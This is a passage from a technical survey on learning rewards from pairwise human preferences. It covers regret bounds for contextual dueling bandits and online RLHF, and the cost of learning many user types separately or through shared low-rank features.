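The volume of the confidence ellipsoid shrinks as the determinant grows. A comparison with a large $s_i$ reduces the volume sharply, but the determinant grows only polynomially in $n$, so there can't be many such comparisons.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of $T_m$ numbers is at most $\sqrt{T_m}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Hence

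$$\mathrm{Reg}_m(T_m)\ \le\ \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{T_m}\sqrt{s_i}\ \le\ \alpha\sqrt{2d\,T_m\log(1+T_m/d)}.$$

Since $\alpha$ contains another $\sqrt d$, the regret for a type that arrives $T_m$ times is of order $(d/\gamma)\sqrt{T_m}$, up to logarithms.

Losses from early rounds stay in the total, but the total grows slowly because each later round adds less. If the loss in round $i$ is $1/\sqrt i$, the total after $n$ rounds is about $2\sqrt n$. After 10,000 rounds, the total is about 199. The first hundred rounds account for 19 of that, and half of it accumulates by about round 2,500. This slow growth depends on the errors continuing to shrink. If the system assigned some comparisons to the wrong type, the resulting bias could add the same amount in every round, and regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

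The same two steps, Cauchy-Schwarz and the potential lemma, also work in the harder setting where an adversary has corrupted some of the feedback. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) separates the rounds that enter the estimate with full weight from those with reduced weight, and applies the two steps to the full-weight rounds.

### Adding up over types

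The total over all types is of order $(d/\gamma)\sum_m\sqrt{T_m}$. A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz, this time over types, gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^M\sqrt{T_m}\ \le\ \sqrt{M\sum_{m=1}^M T_m}=\sqrt{MT},$$

and therefore a total regret of order $(d/\gamma)\sqrt{MT}$, again up to logarithms. Twenty types cost at most $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times as much as one type over the same number of rounds.

The two sides are equal only when every type arrives equally often. Take 10,000 rounds and ignore the common factor $d/\gamma$.

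| Who arrives | $\sum_m\sqrt{T_m}$ | Relative to one type |
|---|---|---|
| One type only | 100 | 1 |
| One type in 81% of rounds, 19 types in 1% each | 280 | 2.8 |
| 20 types in 5% each | 447 | 4.5 |

Reward errors are largest in rounds with a new type. If all types arrive equally often, each gets only 500 rounds and every estimate stays fairly poor, whereas if one type dominates, most rounds use an estimate that is already good. Uneven arrival therefore lowers the bound on the total error, but it does not necessarily reduce the error for users of the rare types.

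No algorithm can avoid the factor $\sqrt M$ without further assumptions. Di and colleagues report that Bengs and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for one population when the number of possible responses is exponential in $d$. If the types' reward functions are unrelated, answers from one type carry no information about another, so the lower bound applies to each type separately. If the types also arrive equally often, the $M$ lower bounds add up to order $d\sqrt{MT}$.

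When each prompt has only $K$ candidate responses, Saha and Gopalan get lower regret with a second algorithm, which eliminates weak candidates in stages. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, and $M$ copies of it would have regret of order $\sqrt{dMT\log K}$. This helps if the chatbot ranks a short list of drafts, but not if it chooses among all possible texts, because $\log K$ is then at least as large as $d$.

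The constants matter as much here as offline. With ten features, 95% confidence and $1/\gamma=9.5$, the one-type bound above drops below 2 per round, the largest possible loss, only after about 46,000 rounds. Twenty equally common types would need more than 900,000 rounds before the guarantee ruled anything out. Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm also starts by choosing pairs at random so that the data cover every direction, and each of $M$ copies would need its own such phase. Di and colleagues avoid this phase by adding a regularisation term to the estimate, which has the same effect as the $4I$ in $V$.

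Di and colleagues also refine the $\sqrt T$. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance of the user's choice in round $t$, which is at most 1/4 and falls towards zero when one response is clearly better. Leaving out logarithms and slope constants, their regret bound is of order

$$d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\sigma_t^2}+d.$$

If users always picked the better response, regret would stop growing at about $d$, the regret from trying each direction once. For $M$ separate copies, the bound becomes $d\sqrt{M\sum_t\sigma_t^2}+Md$. Clear preferences also have a drawback, since they flatten the logistic function and so raise the $1/\gamma$ factor that this formula omits. Even so, when Di and colleagues made choices more predictable by multiplying the true weights by up to 4, their algorithm's regret fell in simulations with five features and 4,000 rounds.

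### Choosing the second response

If the chatbot showed its estimated favourite twice, the user would be equally likely to choose either copy, the feature difference would be zero, and $V$ would not change. The confidence width would also be zero, but the regret could be large. The bound on one round's regret therefore depends on the rule for choosing the pair. Di and colleagues compare three rules, all of which work.

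| Rule for choosing the pair | Bound on the round's regret |
|---|---|
| Keep every response that could still be the best, and show the two with the largest width between them | $2U$ |
| Show the response with the highest estimate, and the rival with the highest sum of its estimate and $2U$ | $1.5U$ |
| Show the pair with the highest sum of estimates plus $U$ | $U$ |

Saha and Gopalan introduced the first rule, which discards the hopeless candidates and then chooses by uncertainty alone. It did slightly worse in Di and colleagues' simulations than the other two rules, which also favour responses with high reward estimates.

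In the chatbot example, thorough users like long answers with references. The pessimistic offline policy never gave them references if the data contained none. Online, a few hundred comparisons of long with short answers would give a good estimate of the weight on length but leave the weight on references unknown. The second rule would then show a long answer without references next to one with them, because the one with references has a large width. If thorough users really value references at 1 point, they pick the answer with references 73% of the time, and the estimate soon reflects this. Uncertainty is a reason to avoid a response offline, because no more data will come, but online it is a reason to try the response, because the user's choice resolves the uncertainty. Researchers call this online principle optimism.

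Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, use a cruder form of exploration. Their system first mixes the option it currently estimates to be best with occasional random choices, then switches to exploiting what it has learned. Regret per round falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so the total is again of order $\sqrt T$. They assume a fixed list of items, prompts that arrive independently from one distribution, and a single population of judges.

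### When optimism compares the wrong pair

A language model can produce too many texts to search every pair for the highest score, so practical methods add an uncertainty bonus to the training objective and draw both responses from the resulting policy. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for such a method on the KL-penalised objective, assuming a single linear reward function. In practice, a small network estimates how often responses like the current one have appeared, and the bonus is proportional to one over the square root of that count. The method improved the results of Zephyr and Llama-3 models on instruction-following benchmarks.

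The count treats each response as if people had judged it alone, but a comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how badly three other optimistic algorithms can perform because of this mismatch. Their first example has no prompts and three responses, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm, VPO, measures uncertainty relative to a fixed mixture consisting mostly of the good response, and it draws both responses in each round from its current policy.

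With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include the good response. VPO's estimates of how the two bad responses compare with the good one are then very uncertain, and optimism leads it to favour the bad ones. It keeps comparing them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good response. It draws the good response with probability at most about $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the algorithm allows for and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Li and Yan prove that if $r_{\max}/\beta\ge3$, then with probability at least 0.16 the loss stays at 1/2 or more per round for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds. At $r_{\max}/\beta=10$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

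An obvious fix is to draw the second response from the fixed mixture. The algorithms XPO and SELM do roughly this, with the reference model as the mixture. But if the reference model nearly always gives a very bad response, the newer response wins almost every comparison, and the system can't learn which of several good responses is best. In Li and Yan's second example, the regret is at least 0.01 per round with probability at least 1/64. The number of such rounds is the smaller of $e^{r_{\max}}/2$ and a number that measures how rarely the reference model gives a good response. The constants 0.01 and 1/64 are small, so the example shows that slow learning is possible, but not that it is common.

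The pair rules of Di and colleagues escape both examples because the width they use belongs to the very pair that the user compares. Li and Yan propose something similar for policies. They compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they also measure uncertainty relative to the policy before. For a fixed set of responses and no prompts, they prove regret of order

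$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

with other factors that grow only polynomially. The proof assumes that the reference model doesn't strongly favour responses that people clearly dislike. The exponent is 1/2 without a penalty and 2/3 at $\beta=1$. The earlier algorithms have bounds of order $\sqrt T$ with a factor exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$, and Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate in $T$ is the unavoidable price of removing that factor.

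### Faster rates with a KL penalty

Offline, the KL penalty made the loss proportional to the square of the reward error. Online this has a striking effect, because the potential lemma already bounds the sum of squares. If a round costs at most a constant times $U^2/\beta$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \lesssim\ \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^T s_t\ \le\ \frac{2d\alpha^2}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\frac Td\Big).$$

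The square root came only from the Cauchy-Schwarz step, which is no longer needed. Since $\alpha^2$ also contains a logarithm, the total grows like $(\log T)^2$. This sketch is original to this report and assumes that the pairs shown to users cover the mistakes the policy can make. Published proofs have to establish or assume this coverage.

Wu and colleagues use the same argument as in the offline setting, that the penalty keeps every candidate policy close enough to the reference model for the data to cover it. The system can therefore always use the best policy under its current estimate, without an uncertainty bonus, and its regret is of order $\log T$. They prove this for the Bradley-Terry model and for preferences that don't come from a reward function. In both cases the whole population shares one set of choice probabilities.

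As in the offline bound, the constant is exponential in $1/\beta$. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out Wu and colleagues' bound for its own preference model and gets a factor of $e^{9/\beta}$, which is about 8,100 at $\beta=1$ and about $10^{39}$ at $\beta=0.1$. Li and Yan mention that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, worked best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02. At such values, a logarithmic bound with this factor guarantees nothing in any realistic number of rounds.

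Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor and show that the fast rate is not peculiar to the KL divergence. Their model allows cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They therefore measure how far a policy falls short of winning half of its comparisons against its strongest opponent, with the penalty included. Call this shortfall $X$, the estimation error $E$, and the distance between the policy and that opponent $D$. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, they show that

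$$X\lesssim E\,D\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\lesssim\sqrt{X/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad X\lesssim E^2/\beta.$$

The first inequality holds because the error matters only to the extent that the two policies differ. The second follows from strong convexity. The penalty curves upwards everywhere, so two policies can be far apart only if the shortfall is large. The same argument works for any strongly convex penalty.

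To control $E$, they assume that the system has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space, by at least an amount $C_{\min}$. Their regret bound is the smaller of two quantities, of order

$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d^2\sqrt{\frac{T}{C_{\min}}}\,\log T,$$

leaving out slope constants. The second takes over when the penalty is weak, so the guarantee never becomes worse than the usual square root. Exponential factors and slow rates are therefore not the only two options, as Li and Yan's conjecture might suggest, if the system can explore every direction from the start. The dimension is the price. Since $1/C_{\min}$ is at least $d$, the first quantity contains at least $d^5$, or 100,000 for ten features. The regret also leaves out half of what users see: one response in each pair comes from the exploration policy, and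 only the other counts.

Zhao and colleagues state their online result as a sample complexity. With a two-stage sampling method and rewards of constant scale, the number of comparisons is of order

$$\max\Big(\frac{D_0^2}{\beta^2},\ \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\Big)\log N,$$

where $D_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the reference model and $N$ is the effective number of candidate reward functions. Poor coverage adds to the cost here instead of multiplying it. Once $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta/D_0^2$, better coverage makes no difference to the order of the bound.

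### When regret stops growing

Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that regret can stay below a constant however many rounds are run. Kang studies the same greedy algorithm as Wu and colleagues but measures regret differently. After each round, regret counts only how much worse the response with the highest estimated reward is than the truly best one, and ignores the responses the randomised policy actually draws.

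This is possible when the set of candidate reward functions is compact and contains the true one, and when, under every candidate, the best response to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. A nearly correct estimate then picks the best response and has no regret. The probability of a larger error falls like $e^{-cn}$ after $n$ rounds, and the sum of these probabilities over all $n$ is finite. By the same argument, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ offline comparisons of the reference model's responses are enough to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$.

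The constant can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$, and every candidate with a wrong favourite has an expected log-loss at least 0.1 higher than that of the true reward function, which is a generous assumption. Kang's formula then gives $c\approx3.6\times10^{-9}$, so the bound on total regret is more than 270 million times the largest possible loss in one round.

The margin condition is also more restrictive than it looks. Suppose rewards depend on one weight, for length, which is negative for brief users and positive for thorough ones. If the candidates include every weight in between, the condition fails because the two answers tie at zero. The author generalises this example. If the candidates form one connected set, the condition can hold only if they all agree on the best response to almost every prompt, because moving gradually between candidates with different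 favourites passes through a tie. The system would then have nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only if the candidates fall into separate groups, such as a finite list of possible user types with clear favourites.

Kang's simulation does not meet the condition because the set of candidate rewards includes one that is zero everywhere. The results still follow the predicted pattern. With six responses and a true margin of 0.27, regret per round was close to zero well before round 100 in runs of 200 rounds. The margin of the true reward function may therefore matter more in practice than the margin of every candidate, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

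### Separate copies of the fast learners

These theorems all concern one population. The last column of the next table gives the author's bounds for $M$ separate copies, one for each known type. These bounds assume that every type meets the theorem's conditions and arrives many times. Constants and factors other than $M$ and $T$ are omitted.

| Result | Benchmark | One population | $M$ separate copies |
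|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gopalan; Di and colleagues | Best response | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{MT}$ |
| Li and Yan | Best penalised policy | $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ | $M^{1/(\beta+2)}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Best penalised policy | $\log T$ | $M\log(T/M)$ |
| Lee and colleagues | Penalised tie with the strongest opponent | $(\log T)^2$ | $M(\log(T/M))^2$ |
| Kang | Best response, scoring only the top-ranked one | constant | $M$ |

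Equal arrival remains the worst case in the first four rows, because the growth of each one-type bound slows as rounds accumulate. The number of types matters more when the one-type bound grows more slowly. When regret grows logarithmically, most of it arises while the system is first learning about a type, and the system must repeat this early learning for each of the $M$ types. Over 10,000 rounds, going from one type to 20 raises a $\sqrt T$ bound from 100 to 447, a factor of 4.5, and a $\log T$ bound from 9.2 to 124, a factor of 13.5.

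Some of the conditions are easier than others to meet for many types at once. The exploration policy that Lee and colleagues require depends on prompts and responses, not on anyone's reward, so one policy can serve all the types that send similar prompts. Kang's constant holds for every candidate reward function, so all types on the list share it if they have the same prompt distribution and reference model. The margin condition is harder to guarantee because a single type that is nearly indifferent between its two favourite responses violates it.

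The fast rates also leave out the reward that users lose to the penalty in every round. For brief users at $\beta=1$, the loss of 0.24 points per prompt would add up to about 2,400 points over 10,000 prompts, even if the system knew their rewards perfectly from the beginning. Regret as Wu and colleagues define it would still be zero, and so would regret as Kang defines it. Regret measured against the short answer that these users want grows in proportion to $T$. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this loss but raises the factor $e^{9/\beta}$ in the logarithmic bound.

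## Learning features that all users share

Learning each type's reward separately wastes data if the types have something in common. For example, users who want brief answers and users who want thorough ones both care about length, so comparisons from either group can be used to learn that length matters. A shared representation uses this overlap by assuming that everyone's rewards depend on the same small set of features, and that users differ only in how much weight they give each feature.

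Let $\phi(x,y)$ again hold the $d$ given features of a response, and let $\theta_m$ hold user $m$'s weights on them. The assumption is

$$\theta_m=U\alpha_m,\qquad\text{so the reward is}\qquad \theta_m^\top\phi(x,y)=\alpha_m^\top\big(U^\top\phi(x,y)\big).$$

All users share the matrix $U$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. (Here $r$ is a number, not a reward function.) $U$ condenses the $d$ given features into $r$ shared ones, and $\alpha_m$ holds user $m$'s weights on those. The learner has to estimate both $U$ and the weights. The shared features may not be interpretable, because rotating $U$ and everyone's weights to match leaves all rewards unchanged.

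Learning a separate reward model for each of $M$ users from $d$ given features requires estimating $Md$ numbers. If the users share $r$ learned features, this falls to about $dr+Mr$. With 500 users, 100 given features and five shared ones, that is 3,000 numbers instead of 50,000.

### Estimating features and weights together

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, suppose that each of $M$ users supplies $n$ labelled comparisons, with the same distribution of prompts and response pairs for everyone. They choose the $U$ and the weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ that together make all $Mn$ choices most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every user's estimate then satisfies

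$$\|\hat\theta_m-\theta_m^\star\|_{\Sigma_m}^2\ \lesssim\ \frac{r^2}{n}+\frac{dr^2\log d+r\log(M/\delta)}{Mn}.$$

The left side is the squared error in the estimated reward differences, averaged over user $m$'s own comparisons. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants, including powers of the slope factor $1/\gamma$. As in the one-type case, the square root of this bound times a coverage coefficient limits the suboptimality of a pessimistic policy.

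The proof starts with the total error over all users. The true and estimated weight matrices both have rank $r$, so their difference has rank at most $2r$, and noise in the choices can push the estimate in only $2r$ directions. Each user adds about $r$ units of noise along these directions. The proof must also allow for every possible set of directions, because the noisy data determine which ones matter, and this adds about $rd\log d$. Leaving out the confidence term, the total squared error is at most about $(Mr+rd\log d)/n$, so the average user's error is at most

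$$\frac{r}{n}+\frac{rd\log d}{Mn}.$$

The average error can be small even when one user's error is large. To bound each user's error, Zhong and colleagues show that the estimated features lie close to the true ones. They use the Davis-Kahan theorem, which bounds how far noise can rotate a subspace. This bound is tight only if users' weights vary strongly in all $r$ directions. Zhong and colleagues assume that the variation is roughly even, so each direction accounts for about $1/r$ of it. Dividing by this share multiplies the average squared error by $r$, which gives the main terms of their theorem. Fitting user $m$'s own $r$ weights to the estimated features adds only another $r/n$.

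The term $r^2/n$ is the error from estimating a user's own weights, and in this bound other users' data cannot reduce it. The term $dr^2\log d/(Mn)$ is the error from estimating the shared features, which shrinks as $M$ grows because all $M$ users' data contribute to the estimate. The small remaining term makes the guarantee hold for all users at once.

The next table shows this for $d=100$, $r=5$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, with all constants set to 1. The last column shows how many comparisons a user would need to reach the same error alone.

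| Users sharing features | Squared error from own weights | Squared error from the features | Error | Comparisons needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (user learns alone) | 0.103 | none | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.37 | 730 |
| 500 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.22 | 2,100 |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 3,800 |
| Unlimited | 0.025 | 0 | 0.16 | 4,100 |

With fewer than about 150 users, the bound for shared learning is worse than the bound for learning alone. The gain also depends heavily on $r$. With ten shared features instead of five, $r^2$ equals $d$, and the bound improves very little however many users take part.

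Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{r/n}$ on each user's error. This is a factor of $\sqrt r$ below the upper bound, and they relate the gap to an open problem in statistics. Part of the gap may arise because the proof of the upper bound treats all the error in users' weights as if it could tilt the shared features, although error within the correct $r$-dimensional subspace does not tilt them.

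### Nonlinear features and new users

Park and colleagues let the shared features be any function of the given ones, such as a neural network with $r$ outputs. For each user $m$, they bound the suboptimality of a pessimistic policy by

$$C_m\sqrt{\frac{r\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{Mn}+\frac{r+\log(M/\delta)}{n}},$$

leaving out slope constants and a small regularisation term. $C_m$ is the user's coverage coefficient. $\mathcal N$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole candidate set closely, and its logarithm plays the role of a parameter count. For linear features, $\log\mathcal N$ is about $dr+Mr$ up to logarithmic factors. The first fraction then becomes $dr^2/(Mn)+r^2/n$, as in the theorem of Zhong and colleagues.

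Park and colleagues adapt the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, replacing $d$ with $r$, to get a bound of order $\sqrt{r/n}$ times the coverage coefficient. For linear features this leaves the same gap of $\sqrt r$ ($\sqrt k$ in their notation), which they leave to future work. For general features they call their method near-optimal because $\log\mathcal N$ can be small. This seems too optimistic, because the candidate set contains every combination of the $M$ users' own weights, and these add about $Mr$ to $\log\mathcal N$ whatever the features are, just as in the linear case. The gap therefore appears to remain for nonlinear features too.

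Park and colleagues also consider a new user who arrives after the features have been learned. The system keeps the features fixed and fits only $r$ weights. If the new user supplies $n_0$ comparisons, the quantity under the square root becomes

$$\frac{r\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{Mn}+\frac{r+\log(1/\delta)}{n_0}.$$

The first term is the error in the features, which the new user cannot reduce. Suppose the features come from the 5,000 users in the table, where the squared error was about 0.027. A new user with 100 comparisons adds 0.08, which brings the squared error to about 0.107 and the error to about 0.33. Without the shared features, that user would need nearly 1,000 comparisons to reach the same error.

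Both theorems assume that $r$ features reproduce every user's reward exactly. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) drops this assumption. It represents each user's reward parameters as the product of a common matrix and a personal one, and its error analysis includes a term for whatever this product cannot express.

### Predicting weights from recorded traits

Low-Rank Contextual RLHF, or LoCo-RLHF, is the method that Lee and colleagues build on their trait-based reward model. Instead of fitting separate weights for each person, it predicts the weights from the traits on record. If the vector $u$ holds a user's $d_u$ traits, the reward is

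$$u^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y),$$

where $\Theta$ is one matrix for the whole population. An unrestricted $\Theta$ has $d_ud$ entries. Lee and colleagues assume that it has rank $r$, which reduces the number of free parameters to about $(d_u+d)r$. They note that the reward model behind InstructGPT has 4,096 units in its last layer. With 20 traits, that many features and rank 3, there are about 12,000 parameters instead of 82,000.

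Every comparison helps to estimate the same matrix, so no one user has to supply many. But the method assumes that a user's traits determine their preferences, so two people with the same recorded traits get the same predicted reward function, even if they consistently choose different answers.

The algorithm, Pessimism in Reduced Subspace (PRS), has three steps. It first fits a rank-$r$ matrix to part of the data, which gives $r$ important directions among the traits and $r$ among the response features. Next, it rotates $\Theta$ to line up with these directions. One block of the rotated matrix links traits and features that both lie outside the important directions. This block's entries are products of two small errors, so the algorithm sets them to zero and re-estimates the others from the rest of the data. Finally, it builds a confidence ellipsoid in the reduced space and picks the policy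 with the highest pessimistic value.

With $N$ comparisons in total, the suboptimality is of order

$$C\sqrt{\frac{(d_u+d)r+\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $C$ is a coverage coefficient. An unrestricted fit would have $d_ud$ in place of $(d_u+d)r$. When the traits are just type labels, Lee and colleagues say that their bound matches the one by Zhong and colleagues. By the author's calculation it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt r$, but it covers only the average loss over types, whereas the estimation theorem of Zhong and colleagues holds for each type.

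The first step needs a starting estimate close to the true matrix. Lee and colleagues suggest using an unrestricted fit when the dataset is large enough. But that fit estimates all $d_ud$ entries, so it may need the extra data that the low-rank assumption was meant to avoid. The amount of extra data does not grow as the target suboptimality shrinks, so it matters less for very large datasets.

Lee and colleagues simulated users with 20 traits and a policy that chose among ten responses with 29 features. They ran each simulation 20 times, using 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons. PRS lost less reward than two policies based on an unrestricted fit, one greedy and one pessimistic, and the greedy policy did worst. The differences grew when most comparisons involved the same two responses. At rank 1, PRS had almost no loss, but its advantage shrank as the rank rose to 5.

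Lee and colleagues also tested PRS on PersonalLLM, a public benchmark with 10,402 prompts. Each prompt has eight responses from different language models, each scored by ten reward models. They used the ten scores as features, drew user traits at random, constructed a low-rank $\Theta$ and simulated choices with the Bradley-Terry model. PRS again lost the least at every rank they tried. Adding irrelevant features hurt the other two policies but hardly affected PRS. Because the researchers simulated the choices and built in the low-rank structure that PRS exploits, the test is evidence that PRS works when rewards are low-rank, but not that real users' rewards are low-rank.

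### How much each user must still contribute

Zhong and colleagues conclude from their theorem that about $r^2$ comparisons can be enough to learn one user's reward when everyone's data are pooled, or about 25 with five shared features. But the theorem applies only if the number of comparisons per user, $n$, is well above $d+\log(M/\delta)$. Each user would have to make well above 100 comparisons in the example, and many thousands with 4,096 features.

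The condition comes from the proof's first lemma, which requires each user's matrix $\Sigma_m$ to be within 10% of the population's. A user who makes fewer than $d$ comparisons covers fewer than $d$ directions, so $\Sigma_m$ has no inverse and can't be that close. The theorem therefore shows that sharing reduces the error when users already supply a lot of data, but it doesn't show that a small amount of data from each user is enough.

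The theorem of Park and colleagues similarly assumes that $n$ is large enough for the data to give an accurate covariance matrix for every candidate set of features at once. For linear features, they put the required $n$ at about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. New users probably need far fewer comparisons, because their features are fixed before their data arrive. The covariance then has to be accurate for only one set of features, and about $r$ comparisons should be enough for that.

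Results for the related ideal-point model help to show when the requirement is unavoidable. In this model, each user prefers items close to a personal ideal point, and everyone measures distance with the same unknown metric. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that if each user makes far fewer than $d$ comparisons, the metric generally cannot be learned at all, even with infinitely many users. Each ideal point has $d$ unknown coordinates, so under any metric, some ideal point can explain a user's few answers. The result changes if the items have low-dimensional structure, because each user's comparisons can then help to learn the metric on a small subspace.

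If each user's tastes have only $r$ unknowns, it may be possible to learn them from fewer than $d$ comparisons. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) study an ideal-point model whose metric has rank $r$. They show that about $r$ comparisons per user are enough for accurate predictions, given on the order of $d^2$ users. For $d=100$, that means about 10,000 users, although they believe a number proportional to $d$ would be enough. Their guarantee bounds the prediction loss averaged over users and randomly chosen pairs, so errors could still be large for a few users. It does not bound the loss of a policy that looks for the best response.

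Canal and colleagues also tested sharing on real judgements from 48 people, who compared pairs drawn from 37 colours. A common metric predicted choices slightly better than separate metrics when each person had made fewer than 20 comparisons, but separate metrics did better when there were many. Colours have only three features here, so learning separate metrics takes unusually little data, but the results suggest that sharing can make predictions worse once people have supplied enough data of their own.

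The later paper *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies low-rank rewards across $T$ tasks and still requires a number of samples that depends on $d$, in proportion to $r(T+d)d^2$. The factor $d^2$ arises because the learner must use the feature vectors that the environment produces instead of designing its own. LoCo-RLHF avoids requiring a minimum number of samples from each user, but only by assuming that recorded traits determine a person's tastes.

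### Tastes that few users share

The theorems of Zhong and Park also assume that users are diverse. To state the condition, define

$$G=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\alpha_m\alpha_m^\top.$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top Gv$ is the average squared weight that users place on that direction. The smallest eigenvalue of $G$ is the lowest such average. If every $\alpha_m$ has length about 1, the $r$ eigenvalues add up to about 1. Both theorems require the smallest eigenvalue to be of order $1/r$, so that no shared feature matters much less than the others across the population.

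Now suppose that one shared feature is whether a screen reader can read an answer aloud easily, and that only a share $p$ of users put any weight on it. If $v$ points along this feature, then

$$v^\top Gv=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(v^\top\alpha_m)^2\le p,$$

because at most $pM$ terms are not zero and none exceeds 1. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most $p$, and it is about $p$ if those users care about little else. With five shared features, the condition calls for an eigenvalue of about 0.2. If 1% of users need screen-reader-friendly answers, it is at most 0.01.

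Repeating the proof with $p$ in place of $1/r$ shows what happens to the bound. The squared error becomes about

$$\frac1p\left(\frac rn+\frac{rd\log d}{Mn}\right).$$

This version is the author's own. It uses a sharper perturbation theorem than the published proof, whose theorem would give a larger error. With 5,000 users and $p=0.01$, the error is about 0.74, compared with 0.17 for evenly spread tastes and 0.32 for learning alone.

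The 1% of users who put weight on the feature are most at risk, because the others lose little if the system gets it wrong. Only these 50 of the 5,000 users provide evidence about the feature, and they supply 50,000 of the five million comparisons. If developers choose too small an $r$, maximum likelihood will also tend to drop this feature before the more popular ones, because it explains few of the recorded choices.

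LoCo-RLHF has the same weakness. A rare taste can make the smallest non-zero singular value of $\Theta$ very small. The algorithm then needs a more accurate starting estimate, and the bound on the block it sets to zero weakens.

Kang extends the constant-regret result to shared features under a narrower diversity condition. The condition requires alternative features to change users' rewards by at least some fixed amount on average, but only if those features would lead to worse choices even when combined with nearly correct user weights. Errors in the features that leave everyone's best response unchanged are therefore exempt. Kang proves that greedy learning has bounded regret under this condition, and that without it every learner in a broad class has at least logarithmic regret.

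For a finite list of users, the original result's compactness and margin conditions appear to guarantee this condition. If the wrong features barely changed users' rewards, the favourites would stay the same and there would be no regret. A rare taste can therefore satisfy the condition for any $p$ above zero. But the fixed amount can shrink as $p$ does, so a bound that is constant over time may still be very large for a rare taste.

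### Choosing whose comparisons to collect

Developers can reduce the problem of rare tastes if they can decide whom to ask. Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Power of Active Multi-Task Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider one target user and $M$ source users whose data may help. They assume that the target's weights are a mixture of the sources' weights:

$$\theta_{\text{target}}=\sum_{m=1}^M\nu_m\theta_m.$$

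Their method collects half the source data evenly and the other half in proportion to $|\nu_m|$, so the most relevant people answer the most questions. The total number of source comparisons needed for suboptimality $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{C\,r(d+M)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sum_m|\nu_m|\Big)^2,$$

up to logarithms, where $C$ is a squared coverage coefficient. Asking everyone equally often replaces the squared sum with $M\sum_m\nu_m^2$, which is never smaller. For a target who is an even mixture of the 50 screen-reader users among 5,000 sources, the squared sum is 1 and its replacement is 100. Targeted collection therefore needs about a hundredth as many comparisons, up to constants.

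If the developers do not know the mixture, they run a pilot. They fit preliminary weights to a few comparisons from the sources and the target, then look for a mixture of the sources' weights that reproduces the target's. In the main phase, the target needs to supply only about $Cr/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, compared with $Cd/\varepsilon^2$ without the sources.

But the pilot fits the target's weights in all $d$ dimensions, without using shared features. Its size does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so Chen and Wang treat it as a minor part of the data needed when $\varepsilon$ is small. If a user will answer only a few questions, the pilot may take up most of them. The method also cannot help with a taste that none of the sources has, because no mixture of their weights can reproduce it. Chen and Wang report no experiments and leave tests on language models to future work.

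### Sharing an environment instead of tastes

Users can also share the dynamics of their environments, as the agents do in *Exploration via Exploitation*, so that an action in a given state has the same effects for all of them. In the paper's first algorithm, PF-UCBVI, a server pools the agents' records of what happened after each action. Each agent then uses the pooled model to plan for its own reward and calculates its own exploration bonus.

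With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the total regret is of order

$$\sqrt{SAMKH^3}$$

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. Learning separately would cost about $M\sqrt{SAKH^3}$, so sharing saves a factor of $\sqrt M$. The agents need neither diverse rewards nor common features.

This is because each agent knows its own reward function from the start. PF-UCBVI learns only the environment's dynamics, so its guarantee doesn't cover learning rewards from comparisons. In the chatbot example, where each prompt gets a single answer, there are no dynamics to learn either. Long conversations do have dynamics, but these include the user's replies, which may well differ between brief and thorough users.

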